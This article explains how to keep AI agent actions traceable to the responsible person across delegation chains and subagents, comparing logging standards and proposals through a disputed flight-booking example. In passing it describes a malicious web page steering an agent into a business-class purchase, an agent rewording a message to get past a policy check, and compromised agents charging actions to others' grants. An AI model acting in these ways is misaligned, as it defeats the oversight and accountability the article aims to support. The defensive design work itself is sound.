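# Preserving traceability when AI agents delegate to other agents and spawn subagents

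## How delegation between agents breaks the link to the person responsible

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that takes actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Agents search the web, write and run code, send messages and buy things. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Agents now also delegate parts of their work to other agents, which may delegate further. Traceability here means that someone can start from an action, such as a payment or a deleted file, and work back through every agent that handled the task to the principal whose request started it. Without traceability, a customer with a complaint does not know which company to contact, and a company with a damaged database may know which account issued the command but not whose request led to it.

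At least one deployer stands between the principal and the action. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines a deployer as the entity that operates an AI system and serves it to users. The deployer need not have developed the underlying model. In the paper's example, Microsoft put OpenAI's systems into its own products. The deployer matters for tracing because it runs the software and so has access to the agent's inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store the inputs to protect users' privacy.

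A subagent is an agent that another agent, rather than a user, has started or called. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, call this distinction "positional and not categorical" because the same software can be a subagent in one task and take instructions directly from a person in the next. Their text is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body that has not adopted it. Each handover from one party to the next is a hop, and the hops in order form a delegation chain. The principal at the start of the chain is the original principal.

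Each hop may transfer a task, some authority, or both. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) borrows its notion of delegation from contract law, where one party transfers contractual duties to another. It applies this notion to a human who authorises an agent, which may then divide that authority among other agents. For instance, an employee might let an email agent read her mailbox, but only from inside the corporate network. The authority transferred can easily be out of proportion to the task, as when an agent asks another to find a cheap flight and gives it unrestricted use of a credit card.

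### Three ways to hand over work

In the simplest case, an agent starts subagents in its own runtime, the software environment in which it is already running. One deployer operates the parent and its subagents, and can in principle read every instruction and reply. A subagent has much less information. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026), an experimental study of safety in multi-agent systems, models this with a subordinate agent that has access only to the instruction it receives, not to the original task or the first agent's reasoning. When a subagent contacts a shop or database, the only identification it provides is often a user account or an API token, a string that a program sends to identify its owner. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *IDs for AI Systems* that such tokens usually belong to a user or a device, and that accounts only distinguish between users. The shop or database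 may therefore be unable to tell the parent and its subagents apart.

An agent can also call a third-party agent service, which a different organisation runs, typically under an existing account or contract. Each organisation then sees only part of what happened. The calling agent's deployer sees the request sent and the answer returned. The service's operator sees the request it received and what its own agent did, including any subagents it started, but not the conversation that led to the request. The principal sees what the first agent reports.

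An agent may also hire another agent that it found for the task, say through an online directory, when the two operators have never dealt with each other. The same people can see the messages as before, but they no longer know who is on the other side. The hired agent's operator has no customer file for the caller and depends on whatever identification the caller presents, and the principal may never learn the operator's name. Current agents also handle this arrangement worst. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools with a defined input and output, but struggle when they face long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Work between peers is also harder to trace, because a tool call leaves one request and one reply to record, while two peers may negotiate over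 twenty messages, possibly without stating the final instruction in full in any of them.

### The cheap flight

Kühlewind and Birkholz illustrate most of the difficulty with one example. A user asks an agent to book a cheap flight. That agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent. The user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket and wants a refund, but has no way to find out which of the three agents was at fault.

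Suppose also that the user set a budget of 400 euros, the ticket cost 1,900 euros, and the user's agent first started a subagent in its own runtime to search for prices. The subagent and the two sums are added to the draft's example for illustration. The chain from the user to the airline now has three hops, and another hop connects the user's agent to the subagent.

The error could have occurred at several points in the chain. The price-search subagent may have returned a fare that no longer existed. The user's agent may have asked the agency for "the Tuesday flight" and left out the 400-euro limit. The agency's agent may have received the limit, found nothing under it and booked anyway, or the airline's agent may have sold a business-class seat when asked for economy. The charge on the user's card is 1,900 euros in every case. The deployer of the user's agent can check the first two explanations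 against its own records, but it needs the agency's and the airline's records to check the others. The airline has the passenger's name because it cannot issue a ticket without one, but that name doesn't show who authorised the purchase or up to what price.

A trace that could settle the dispute has to answer five questions, and the answers lie with different parties.

| Question | Answer in the flight example | Who can see it |
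|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | The user, as original principal | The user and the deployer of the user's agent |
| What did they authorise? | One cheap flight, for at most 400 euros | The same two; the agency and airline only if the limit travelled with the request |
| Who acted? | The airline's agent, at the request of the agency's agent | The airline and the agency |
| What did it do? | Issued a non-cancellable business-class ticket for 1,900 euros | The airline, and everyone who received the confirmation |
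| Where did the instruction change? | Unknown until someone compares the message at each hop with the one before | No single party |

The last question is difficult because instructions often change when one agent passes them to another, and usually should. *Delegated Misalignment* distinguishes between forwarding a task unchanged and forwarding a transformed version, in which the agent has split the task up, left out sensitive context or reworded the intent. An agent that withholds the user's medical reason for travelling, for example, changes the instruction but protects the user's privacy. An investigator who compared all the messages in the flight case would find several differences, of which perhaps only one led to the 1,500-euro cost.

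### Identifiers, logs, hashes, signatures and tokens

Nearly every proposal for answering these questions combines a few tools that are much older than AI agents.

An identifier is a string that refers to one particular thing. In Kühlewind and Birkholz's sample records, "agent-42" acts on behalf of "user-123", and the label "trace-abc" appears in every record for the same piece of work. Identifiers are useful only when different parties write down the same one, and they prove nothing by themselves because anyone can copy a string.

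Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs. The deployer can keep one, and so can the provider of any service the agent uses. Chan, Ezell and colleagues note that the deployer's log better shows how a tool affected the agent's behaviour, while the provider's log better shows what the tool itself brought about. At least three companies' logs hold records of the flight. Each log is as reliable as the company that keeps it, and that company can usually edit it.

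Hashes help detect edits. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a piece of data. Changing "400" to "4,000" in the booking request produces a completely different hash, and with a sound method nobody can feasibly construct a second text with the same hash. The agency could therefore give an outsider the hash on the day the request arrives, keep the text to itself, and produce it only if a dispute arises. The outsider would then recompute the hash to check whether the text has changed.

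A digital signature ties data to the holder of a key. The signer computes it from the message with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature on the booking request shows that whoever held the agency's secret key signed exactly those words, but not that the words were true or that the holder was supposed to have the key.

The remaining tool is the access token, usually signed data that an agent presents to show what it may do and for whom. A sample token in the IETF draft permits "agent-42" to write to a calendar service until 11:00 on a given day, and lists the user and the agent as the chain so far. A token for the flight could carry the 400-euro limit. If the airline's system checked the limit, the sale at 1,900 euros would fail, and preventing the sale is better than recording it. Token formats differ in how much of the chain they can hold, and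 no format helps if the agent requesting the token leaves out the limit.

### What the first proposals made of subagents

The idea of tying an agent's actions to a person is older than most delegation between agents. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that OpenAI published in 2023, set the goal that at least one human or legal entity should answer for every uncompensated direct harm. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent for the ingredients of a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys an expensive flight to Japan. The model's developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have required approval, the user could have withheld purchasing power, and the airline could have insisted on a human's consent. Even with only one agent involved, each party can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case the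 blame falls on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the outcome.

For attribution, they proposed giving each running instance of an agent a unique identifier, comparable to a business registration, with information about the "user-principal" and other details relevant to accountability. They wanted the identifier to be generally optional, to limit surveillance, but a bank or other third party could demand it before a high-stakes transaction. They expected criminals to forge identifiers and considered robustness an important challenge.

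Shavit and colleagues do not mention subagents in that proposal. A few pages later, in discussing how to shut agents down, they write that the original user should be able to stop every subagent that an agent has started, but they leave open how deployers could ensure this. Stopping all of an agent's subagents requires a list of them, and an identifier that names only the user is a poor basis for such a list. In the flight case, if every agent in the chain carried only the user's name, the airline's records would identify the traveller but not the agent that lost the budget.

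The current framing of the subagent problem largely comes from *Visibility into AI Agents*, by Chan, Ezell and colleagues. They wrote that an agent could call copies of itself, or even train or program another agent, and might well do so if it were cheap and fast. Each subagent adds a point of failure because it may malfunction, be compromised by an attacker or otherwise act against the user's intentions. If that happens, stopping the first agent may not be enough. They also acknowledged that "we lack methods for determining when an agent has created a sub-agent."

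The paper assesses three measures, each with some bearing on subagents. Agent identifiers indicate whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and possibly which one. An attached "agent card" could note whether a user or another agent deployed the instance. Real-time monitoring analyses an agent's activity as it happens, and could flag an agent that runs a large number of subagents. Activity logs are for investigating afterwards, and investigators might combine several to learn how a malfunction spreads from agent to agent.

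The conceded gap affects all three measures, however, because someone has to know that a subagent exists before filling in its card, counting it or looking for its log. This is not a serious obstacle inside a single deployer's runtime, where the deployer's own software starts the subagents. It is an obstacle when an agent reaches a second model through another company's interface, since neither company sees both ends of the exchange. Undeclared subagents are also still a hard case. Chan, Ezell and colleagues did not press for immediate adoption in any case. They warned that if agents stand in for people in most activities, information about agents becomes information about their users.

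Later in 2024, *IDs for AI Systems*, which shares several authors with that paper, added the missing relation. Its IDs belong to instances, each roughly one chat session, and can list the instances that created them and those they have created. In the paper's example, one instance in an influence campaign creates many "descendant" instances, each working on a single target. An investigator who caught one descendant could follow the link to its "ancestor" and from there to the rest. This requires the link to be genuine, so the paper suggests that issuers sign their IDs to prevent forgery. It recommends limited experiments, most promisingly in high-stakes uses such as financial transactions.

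### A thousand agents

Agent teams have grown much larger since then. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 1,000 agents produced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. An earlier run, published in September 2026, had taken dozens of agents and a human researcher 11 days. In the new run, a lead agent had instructions to split the problem and hand out the parts to 999 helpers. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and log finished work.

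This case is about as easy to trace as delegation at such a scale can be. The researchers set up all 1,000 agents themselves, so there were no hidden subagents to detect. Each agent worked in its own sealed environment with a single gateway as its only outside connection, and an automatic monitor reviewed every action. Even so, no person could have followed it all. If the agents were busy throughout, they worked 28,700 agent-hours, and a reader who spent one minute on each agent-hour would need about 480 hours. It is also not obvious whose instruction a given helper was carrying out at a given moment, since it could have been acting on an assignment from the lead or on another helper's note.

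Those favourable conditions disappear without a single operator. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of an "accountability vacuum" in long chains, and doubts that it is feasible or even reasonable to expect a human user to audit an agent many hops away. *AI Identity*, an April 2026 review, claims that once an agent delegates to a second and the second to a third, no production system can establish who authorised the final action and who is responsible for it. That claim is sweeping, and it covers chains as ordinary as the one that sold the 1,900-euro ticket.

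Part of the problem is what developers are taught to log. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the caller's identity, the task, the token, the time and the outcome for every call between agents over the A2A protocol. Its sample entry has a dozen fields, including the calling agent, the receiving agent, the permissions in force and an identifier for the whole workflow, but none for the original principal. If the airline kept such an entry for the ticket, it would find the agency's agent listed as the caller. To trace the ticket back to the traveller and the 400 euros, it would have to take the workflow identifier to the agency, which would help only if the agency had used the same one.

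## Deciding what to record: who authorised an action and what caused it

If the airline and the agency had used the same workflow identifier, they could establish that the ticket and the booking request belonged to one job, but not who had permitted the purchase. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* includes a sample log entry with a field that a comment sets aside for delegation chains, but the field holds only an identifier for the task that triggered the current one. The agent that triggers a purchase may have had no authority to permit it, and the permission may have been given days earlier. An investigator needs to know both who permitted the purchase and what triggered it, but existing tracing tools mostly record the trigger.

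The distinction between who authorised an action and what caused it rarely matters in a conventional application, because a person logs in and everything in the session happens under that login. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes an "attribution gap" in systems of agents, where each agent presents a valid credential and every check succeeds, but nobody preserves the link from the final call to the task that a person approved. The paper describes such calls as more dangerous than unauthenticated ones because they look legitimate. It cites a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions to a human sponsor across all their environments.

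### The execution graph and the authority graph

In the execution graph, each node is an event, such as a search, a message or a payment, and arrows run from each event to the events it caused. Engineers already build such graphs through distributed tracing. Each program labels its work with the trace identifier it received from its caller and the identifier of the caller's step, known as a span. It then passes the trace identifier on to any program it calls. In the flight case, if every company passes on the trace identifier, a path leads from the user's agent to the ticket.

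In the authority graph, each node is a grant of authority, and an arrow runs from each grant to any grant made under it. For example, the user permits the first agent to buy one cheap flight for at most 400 euros. When that agent tells its subagent to search for prices, it makes a narrower grant that covers looking up fares but not buying tickets.

A further relation connects the two graphs by linking each event to the grant under which it happened. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (Mishra and Sharad, 2026) represents this relation as a set of pairs (*d*, *e*), where event *e* happened under grant *d*. Ordinary logs don't record these pairs.

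The two graphs can have different shapes. Suppose the airline's system is down when the user's agent first tries to book, and a scheduler restarts the agent the next morning. The new attempt will normally get a new trace identifier although the user's permission has not changed, so one grant spans two traces. A single trace can also contain several grants. The agency's agent acts because the user's agent asked it to, but it may pay the airline from the agency's account, under authority that the agency gave it. Anyone who treats a trace as the unit of accountability will overlook the second booking attempt, and may wrongly attribute the agency's spending decision to the traveller.

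Once records contain both kinds of identifier, the mismatch is easy to measure. Mishra and Sharad count the causally separate pieces of execution under each grant and flag any grant with more than one. They also flag any connected piece of execution that contains more than one grant. Retries and parallel searches routinely produce these flags, so a flag doesn't indicate a fault.

Surapani and colleagues also draw two graphs, but pair the authority graph with one that tracks content, such as the path of a web page's text into an agent's decision. The difference matters if a malicious page contains an instruction to upgrade to business class. The execution graph may show only that the agent read the page before buying the ticket, while a content graph could show that the page's text influenced the purchase. In the authority graph, the purchase still falls under the user's grant because the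 agent used the user's authority to make it. Mishra and Sharad accept this consequence, and their method attributes an action to a grant whether or not the user wanted it.

### Six events and two grants

Mishra and Sharad argue that nobody can in general work out afterwards, from logs and traces, which grant authorised an action. In their example, one agent holds two grants over overlapping periods. The agent uses a file store (Drive), a chat service (Slack) and a wiki (Confluence), and leaves six events in two traces.

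| Event | Action | Trace | Grant, if assigned by trace | Grant, if Drive is one task | Another possible assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a Drive file | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Read Slack | B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | Read another Drive file | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Read Confluence | B | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | Post to Slack | B | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 | Write to Drive | A | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The paper presents the assignment by trace and the assignment by tool as two different answers that fit the same telemetry (the automatically collected logs and traces). In the printed example, however, the two are identical, because all three Drive events belong to trace A and trace A contains nothing else.

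The last column, added here, shows that the slip is easy to fix. One grant might have allowed an agent to read a file and a chat channel and post a summary in Slack, and the other to read a file and a wiki page and update a document. This division fits the six records as well as the assignment by trace does. There are 62 ways to divide six events between two grants so that each gets at least one.

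A second example in the paper does work as intended. An agent alternates between a document tool and Slack, and each of its five actions gets its own trace. Grouping by time gives one task, grouping by tool gives two, and grouping by trace gives five.

The general proof assumes that the telemetry consists of events, the causal links between them and attributes such as actor, action and time, and that no attribute encodes the grant. Two or more events can be divided between two grants in more than one way. The telemetry is identical for each assignment because it doesn't include the grant, so no method that has only the telemetry can determine which assignment is correct. Mishra and Sharad call this non-identifiability.

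### How much the proof establishes

The result follows almost directly from the assumption. If someone deletes a column from a table and the other columns don't determine it, nobody can restore it with certainty, and the proof states that fact carefully. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar about policies. If a rule requires prior approval and no record has a field for approvals, an auditor cannot decide whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains. The paper describes its own proposition as "not a deep result", and this result isn't deep either.

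Good guesses are also still possible under this result, because the grants in the proof are bare labels, while real grants have dates, limits and permitted tools. For example, an investigator who knew that grant 1 did not cover Slack could rule out the last column of the table. Empirical study would be needed to find out how often such clues would settle a real case.

The assumption may not hold for some existing logs. If an authorisation system issues a separate token for each grant, and every service logs the token's identifier, the logs already identify the grant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* comes close to this, but its sample log entry stores only the token's permissions, so two grants with the same permissions would look alike.

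The proof supports recording the grant when the action happens, because later analysis cannot reconstruct a missing record with certainty. It doesn't favour any particular format or show that authority and causality usually diverge. Where every grant produces exactly one trace, a trace identifier would be enough to identify the grant.

### What the identifier has to guarantee

Mishra and Sharad call a system delegation-observable if someone can list every event under a grant, including events under grants made from it, without guessing from timestamps. The list must stay complete when tasks overlap, agents retry or several agents take part. They derive four requirements for the records from this definition and add five invariants, which are rules that must always hold for the records to keep their meaning. Four of the invariants correspond closely to the requirements.

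| Requirement | Invariant | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Every event carries the identifier of a lasting grant | An identifier always refers to the same grant | A reused identifier mixes the actions of two tasks |
| Records keep authority separate from causality | One grant may span several traces, and one trace several grants | Retries and parallel work fall outside the task they belong to |
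| Records show which grants came from other grants | A subagent's grant inherits its parent's identifier or points to it | Nobody can list everything done under the original grant |
| Records from all tools use common terms for actions and resources | The terms stay the same across tools | Investigators need a separate search for every tool |
| None | Where records serve as evidence, the issuer ties the identifier to an authenticated principal | A compromised agent can charge its actions to someone else's grant |

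The definition does not really require a common vocabulary. An investigator could list all the events under a grant even if one service wrote "readFile" and another wrote "download". She would need common terms to answer the useful but separate question of whether any of those events shared a confidential file.

A session number fails for more basic reasons. A subagent in another runtime opens its own session, and a retry may open another, so one grant ends up with several numbers. The numbers also don't link the subagent's session to the session that started it.

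A developer could solve part of this by adding a free-form delegation identifier to each log entry. If every agent copied the identifier faithfully and every subagent inherited it, an investigator could list everything done under the grant. Mishra and Sharad object that no rules determine who may issue such an identifier or how a subagent's new identifier relates to the old one. An empty field might mean that no grant existed or that a program lost the identifier on the way. An agent could also copy an identifier from someone else's task. These objections are sound, but the paper's experiments never test a free-form identifier, so they don't show how often it would fail in practice.

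The paper's alternative combines a record format, called the Common Information Model (CIM), with a gateway, which is software on the path between agents and their tools. For each tool call, the gateway identifies the target and the operation, attaches or checks the delegation identifier, translates the operation into a common verb (for example, "addMember" becomes "share") and writes the event. If the identifier is missing, the gateway records the grant as unknown rather than leaving the field blank. It also keeps its own observations separate from labels the agent supplied, which it treats as hints. It does not need to read prompts or file contents.

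In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to summarise fourth-quarter sales. The agent reads the sales spreadsheet and searches the customer database, then opens a table of employees' pay and posts a detailed breakdown to a large Slack channel. These four events look unremarkable in separate logs, but under one delegation identifier a reviewer can see that the task has moved well beyond sales with no new grant to explain it. The reviewer still cannot tell from the identifier whether the agent made a mistake, followed a malicious instruction or had a good reason.

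### The experiments

Mishra and Sharad tested how badly investigators would do without the identifier. They simulated 10,000 users and 100,000 agents sharing a million files, 1,000 code repositories and 100 chat channels. Between 10% and 40% of users had two or more grants active at once, and only 60–80% of events carried a trace identifier. They ran three workflows 3,000 times each. One reads from several tools in parallel and combines the results, another creates cooperating subagents, and the last involves many retries.

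They compared CIM with three ways of guessing which events belong together. The trace-only method groups events by trace identifier, or by session or task number if that is missing, and leaves events with none of these ungrouped. The time-window method groups events that occur within 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 2 minutes, and the reported results use whichever window did best on each workflow. The hybrid method starts from traces and sessions, then merges groups that are close in time and share a user, agent instance and tool. They consider the hybrid method the strongest of the three and close to current practice in security monitoring.

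Ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the telemetry, so 1 is ideal. Recall is the share of a grant's events that the method put in the right group. The table gives medians, with the 5th percentile of recall in brackets.

| Workflow | Measure | Trace only | Time window | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel reads | Ambiguity | 1 | 169 | 1,543 |
| Parallel reads | Recall | 0.06 (0.03) | 1 (0.79) | 1 (1) |
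| Subagents | Ambiguity | 1 | 10,856 | 107,718 |
| Subagents | Recall | 1 (0.50) | 1 (1) | 1 (1) |
| Retries | Ambiguity | 1 | 130 | 1,107 |
| Retries | Recall | 0.04 (0.03) | 1 (0.68) | 1 (1) |

These figures come from the paper's results table, which its text contradicts. The text attributes the ambiguity of 10,856 to the trace-only method and the recall of 0.79 to the hybrid, but the table lists both under the time window. The conflict affects the conclusion because, if the table is right, the hybrid method found every event for at least 95% of grants in all three workflows.

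However, a method could score a perfect recall of 1 for every grant by putting a whole day's events into one group, which would be useless. Ruling this out requires precision, the share of events in a group that belong there, which the paper does not report.

A low ambiguity score does not show that a method is accurate, because it can mean a single wrong answer. The trace-only method scores an ideal 1 on parallel reads while missing 94% of a typical grant's events. The definition is also puzzling, because ambiguity is the number of groupings that fit the telemetry, and that number should not depend on the method used to guess the grouping. The reported numbers presumably come from a narrower count.

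The subagent workflow gives the least support to the paper's main claim. In that simulation each grant produced a single connected trace, so authority and causality coincided. Parallel reads split a typical grant into 35 causally separate pieces, and retries split one into 55. Mishra and Sharad call the subagent result a coincidence of their set-up. They may well be right, since agents in different runtimes often lose the trace. But the experiment still gives no evidence that delegation to subagents makes the authority and causality graphs diverge, as retries and parallel calls do.

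CIM scores 1 on both measures "by construction", as the authors acknowledge, and only for events that pass through the gateway. The gateway also supplies the correct answers used to score every method. In the simulation it covered 80% of tool calls, so recall over everything the agents did would presumably have been nearer 0.8.

A smaller test measured CIM's overhead by running the three workflows 50 times each with real tool calls, which produced about 70,000 events. CIM increased record size from 341 to 588 bytes and added 0.01 milliseconds to a typical call, or 0.29 milliseconds at the 95th percentile. At the volumes assumed in the simulation, the extra 247 bytes per record would add between 1 and about 250 gigabytes a day before compression. Nian and colleagues measured a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds for a system that also checks each action in advance and makes its records tamper-evident.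 Searches ran no faster with CIM but took fewer operations to write, 1 to 3 instead of 5 to 14 by the paper's count.

Whether a company needs the extra field depends on how often its grants overlap and its traces break, and simulated workloads can't show how often that happens. Mishra and Sharad describe their settings as a stress test and chose ranges that would expose failures. Both work for Splunk, a Cisco company that sells software for collecting and analysing logs, and so has an interest in the results. The argument for recording the grant doesn't depend on their figures, but an independent measurement on real company logs would show how much difference recording it makes.

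Events that bypass the gateway are a limit of both the design and the experiment. An employee could call a service directly or use a personal device. The paper argues that a gap is visible when a tool on the company's list produces no events, but the agent may not have used that tool. The gap becomes informative if the company forces all traffic through the gateway. An employee could also split one suspicious task into many small grants, such as ten that each read one sensitive document and an eleventh that shares them. Searching by grant would miss the pattern, so an investigator would have to search by principal.

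### What existing standards can express

The World Wide Web Consortium's *Trace Context* (2021) is the standard way to pass trace identifiers between web services. Each request carries a header with a 16-byte trace identifier, an 8-byte identifier for the caller's current step and a flag for whether the caller may have recorded that step. Each service keeps the trace identifier, replaces the caller's step identifier with its own and sends the header on. This is enough to build an execution graph if every service takes part.

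W3C intends the header only for linking traces, not for carrying authority, and forbids personal information in it. A service may also start a new trace for privacy reasons, for instance on requests to or from outside companies. If the airline did this, the link between the agency and the airline would be lost, where the traveller most needs it. Many systems also record only a sample of requests to save money, which is reasonable for finding slow software but not for establishing who ordered a ticket.

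OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for collecting telemetry, builds on such traces. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* define standard names for what happens when a program creates or calls an agent. The fields include the agent's identifier, name and version, the model, and a conversation identifier. A later version separates calls to remote agents from calls within one process and adds a span for whole workflows. A developer could therefore see that one agent called another and which software ran.

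None of these fields records the principal or the grant. The software company TinyFish makes this point in *The OTel GenAI Spec Has an Implicit Reader*, arguing that the conventions serve a developer looking for a bug, while an auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent and within what limits. The conversation identifier doesn't help, since it has the same weaknesses as a session number. The conventions are also unfinished. According to Wang's *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (2026), they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August.

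Kube Agentic Networking's *Observability in Agentic Networking* is a proposal for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. It combines Trace Context with Baggage, a companion W3C header that carries values chosen by the application, and uses Baggage to pass on identifiers for the agent and the user who delegated authority. It also recommends keeping one trace identifier across retries, which would prevent some of the fragmentation in Mishra and Sharad's simulation. But two tasks that the same user gave the same agent would carry the same identifiers for user and agent, and the proposal has no field for the grant or its parent.

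W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general model for recording where things came from, includes a relation for delegation. The model describes entities such as files, activities such as bookings, and agents, which can be people, organisations or software. The delegation relation, actedOnBehalfOf, links a delegate to the agent responsible for it. It can also have an identifier and specify the activity that the delegation covers. In W3C's example, a student acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for a university. All of them are responsible in some way, but the model doesn't specify how much responsibility each one bears.

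Surapani and colleagues equate a series of these links with the delegation chain, which is correct only if the links include the optional activity. Suppose the agency's agent works for the traveller's agent on Monday and hires a hotel-search agent for another customer on Tuesday. Without the activities, the links form a chain from the hotel search to the traveller, even though the traveller had no part in that search.

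PROV's delegation relation also links agents rather than grants. Two grants between the same user and agent therefore need separate link identifiers, and the relation cannot record that one grant came from another. Developers can work around this by recording each grant as an entity and marking later grants as derived from earlier ones. Mishra and Sharad note that CIM could take the form of such a PROV profile, with added rules for issuing identifiers and marking missing data.

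| Standard or proposal | Which event led to which | Which agent acted | For whom | Under which grant | Which grant that came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Context | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Kube Agentic Networking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| PROV | Yes | Yes | Yes | With optional identifiers | Only if grants are entities |
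| CIM | With optional trace fields | Yes | Yes | Yes | With an optional parent field |

Researchers have begun to adapt PROV to AI agents. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) extends it to workflows that agents steer. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that PROV already covers the use, production and derivation of data, but has no relation for one piece of content supporting or contradicting another. The flight dispute depends on such a relation. A PROV record could show that the agency's request to the airline derived from the request of the user's agent, but not that the 400-euro limit was lost between the two.

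### The fields an event needs

CIM requires seven fields for each event: the time, an event identifier, the delegation identifier, the user, the agent, the tool and the action. The action is one of a few common verbs, such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke". For the airline ticket, the entry would show that an agent acting for this user under this grant invoked the airline's booking tool at a certain time. It would not contain the fare, class or limit.

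The parent grant field is optional, although the paper's own requirements include a record of which grants were derived from others. The field can be left out only when a subagent works under the same identifier as its parent. A subagent with its own grant, like the price-search subagent, needs the field, or its actions cannot be traced to the user's request. The field also holds only one parent, so it cannot describe a grant that combines authority from two.

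*SARC* (2026), a framework for building governance rules into agent systems, requires each entry to contain the whole chain from the original principal to the current agent, the authority left after combining every limit along the chain, and the rules that the system checked, with their results. It also distinguishes the agent that chose an action from the agent that carried it out. If the user's agent chose the 1,900-euro fare and a booking subagent only submitted the order, a single "agent" field could not show both roles. The drawback is that each entry grows with the chain, whereas a parent field stays the same size and an investigator can use it to look up the rest.

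Measured against the five questions that a trace must answer, the seven required fields leave these gaps:

| Question | Fields that CIM requires | Fields worth adding |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked? | User | None, if someone has verified the user's identity |
| What did they authorise? | Delegation identifier | Parent grant, and a separate record of each grant's limits |
| Who acted? | Agent, tool | The particular running instance, and the agent that chose the action |
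| What did it do? | Time, event identifier, action | The object of the action, the amount and the outcome |
| Where did the instruction change? | None | Trace and span identifiers, and a hash of each instruction received and sent |

The hashes follow the Kubernetes proposal's suggestion to refer to prompts by hash instead of logging their full text. At least one party still has to keep the full text to show how an instruction changed.

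Logs should also record failed attempts and approvals. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, runs into a policy check, rewrites the message and sends it after a person approves. A log with only the final email cannot show whether the agent corrected a mistake or found a way round the rule. If the log contains no approval, an auditor cannot tell whether nobody approved the email or the system failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but they consider the problem unsolved.

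## Giving each subagent an identity and recording its parent

A log's agent field may not show what acted, because it can hold several kinds of name. The airline might identify the buyer of the 1,900-euro ticket by its model, product, running copy or role in the booking. TripHelper, in the table, is an invented product.

| What the identifier refers to | Example | How long it stays the same | What it leaves open |
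|---|---|---|---|
| A model | The trained model inside TripHelper | Until its developer retrains it | Which company ran it |
| A software product | TripHelper, with its instructions and tools | Until the operator changes them | Which of many copies acted |
| A running instance | TripHelper copy 7f3a, started at 10:01 | For one run | What the copy had permission to do |
| A role in one task | Price search for this booking | For one grant | Which copy did the work, if a retry replaced one |

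The rows adapt four levels from *AI Identity*, which calls them model, agent, workload and delegated identity. Two companies that deploy the same model share a model-level identity, even if their agents behave differently. The review places most identity-related weaknesses at the product level, because an attacker can alter an agent's instructions or steal its credentials without touching the model. Unlike the other levels, a role consists of authority received from someone, and a model, a product or an instance can hold it.

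An instance here means an agent with its own history. *IDs for AI Systems* uses the word for one user and one history of interaction, while infrastructure engineers usually mean a process on a machine. A parent and a subagent in the same runtime have separate histories, so they are two instances in the paper's sense, even though a single process may run both. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) also point out in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that one piece of hardware can handle requests for several instances at once.

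### Software and instance at the IETF

The difference between a product and a running copy came up at the IETF's 127th meeting, in San Francisco in November 2026. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of the working groups for OAuth and Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE). OAuth is a standard that lets a program use part of someone's account without knowing the password. The groups discussed OAuth's client identifier, the string that names the program making a request. Flanagan writes that engineers have not always been precise about whether it identifies a piece of software or one running instance of it.

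That imprecision does little harm with conventional programs. Copies of a calendar app all do much the same thing, and the user's account distinguishes one copy's requests from another's. But a parent agent and its subagent can be copies of the same program working for the same user, so neither the client identifier nor the account distinguishes them, even though one may have permission to spend 400 euros and the other only to look up fares.

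Flanagan asks what a service needs to know when it deals with a subagent, and the answer depends on what the service will use the information for. Before selling a ticket, an airline needs to know that the buyer has authority to pay for it, but Flanagan notes that this need not involve the name of the person who gave that authority. To stop a subagent that sends thousands of faulty requests, the airline needs an instance identifier, because blocking the client identifier would shut out every customer of the product.

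### From the subagent's start to its end

Kühlewind and Birkholz's draft contains most of the parts of a procedure for identifying subagents, though it doesn't arrange them as one sequence. For the price-search subagent, the steps could be:

1. The runtime creates an identifier that no other instance has used and records the parent's identifier with it.
2. The software running the subagent generates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one. An identity authority checks that software and issues a credential with the identifier, the public key and an expiry time, perhaps 30 minutes ahead.
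3. The runtime writes a delegation record that names the parent, the subagent, the grant and its limits.
4. The subagent's software signs each request with the secret key. The fare service checks the signature against the credential and logs the instance identifier.
5. When the subagent finishes, fails or runs out of time, the runtime records which of these happened and when, and withdraws the grant.

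Ordinary software should carry out these steps, because a language model could invent an identifier or repeat one that it has read.

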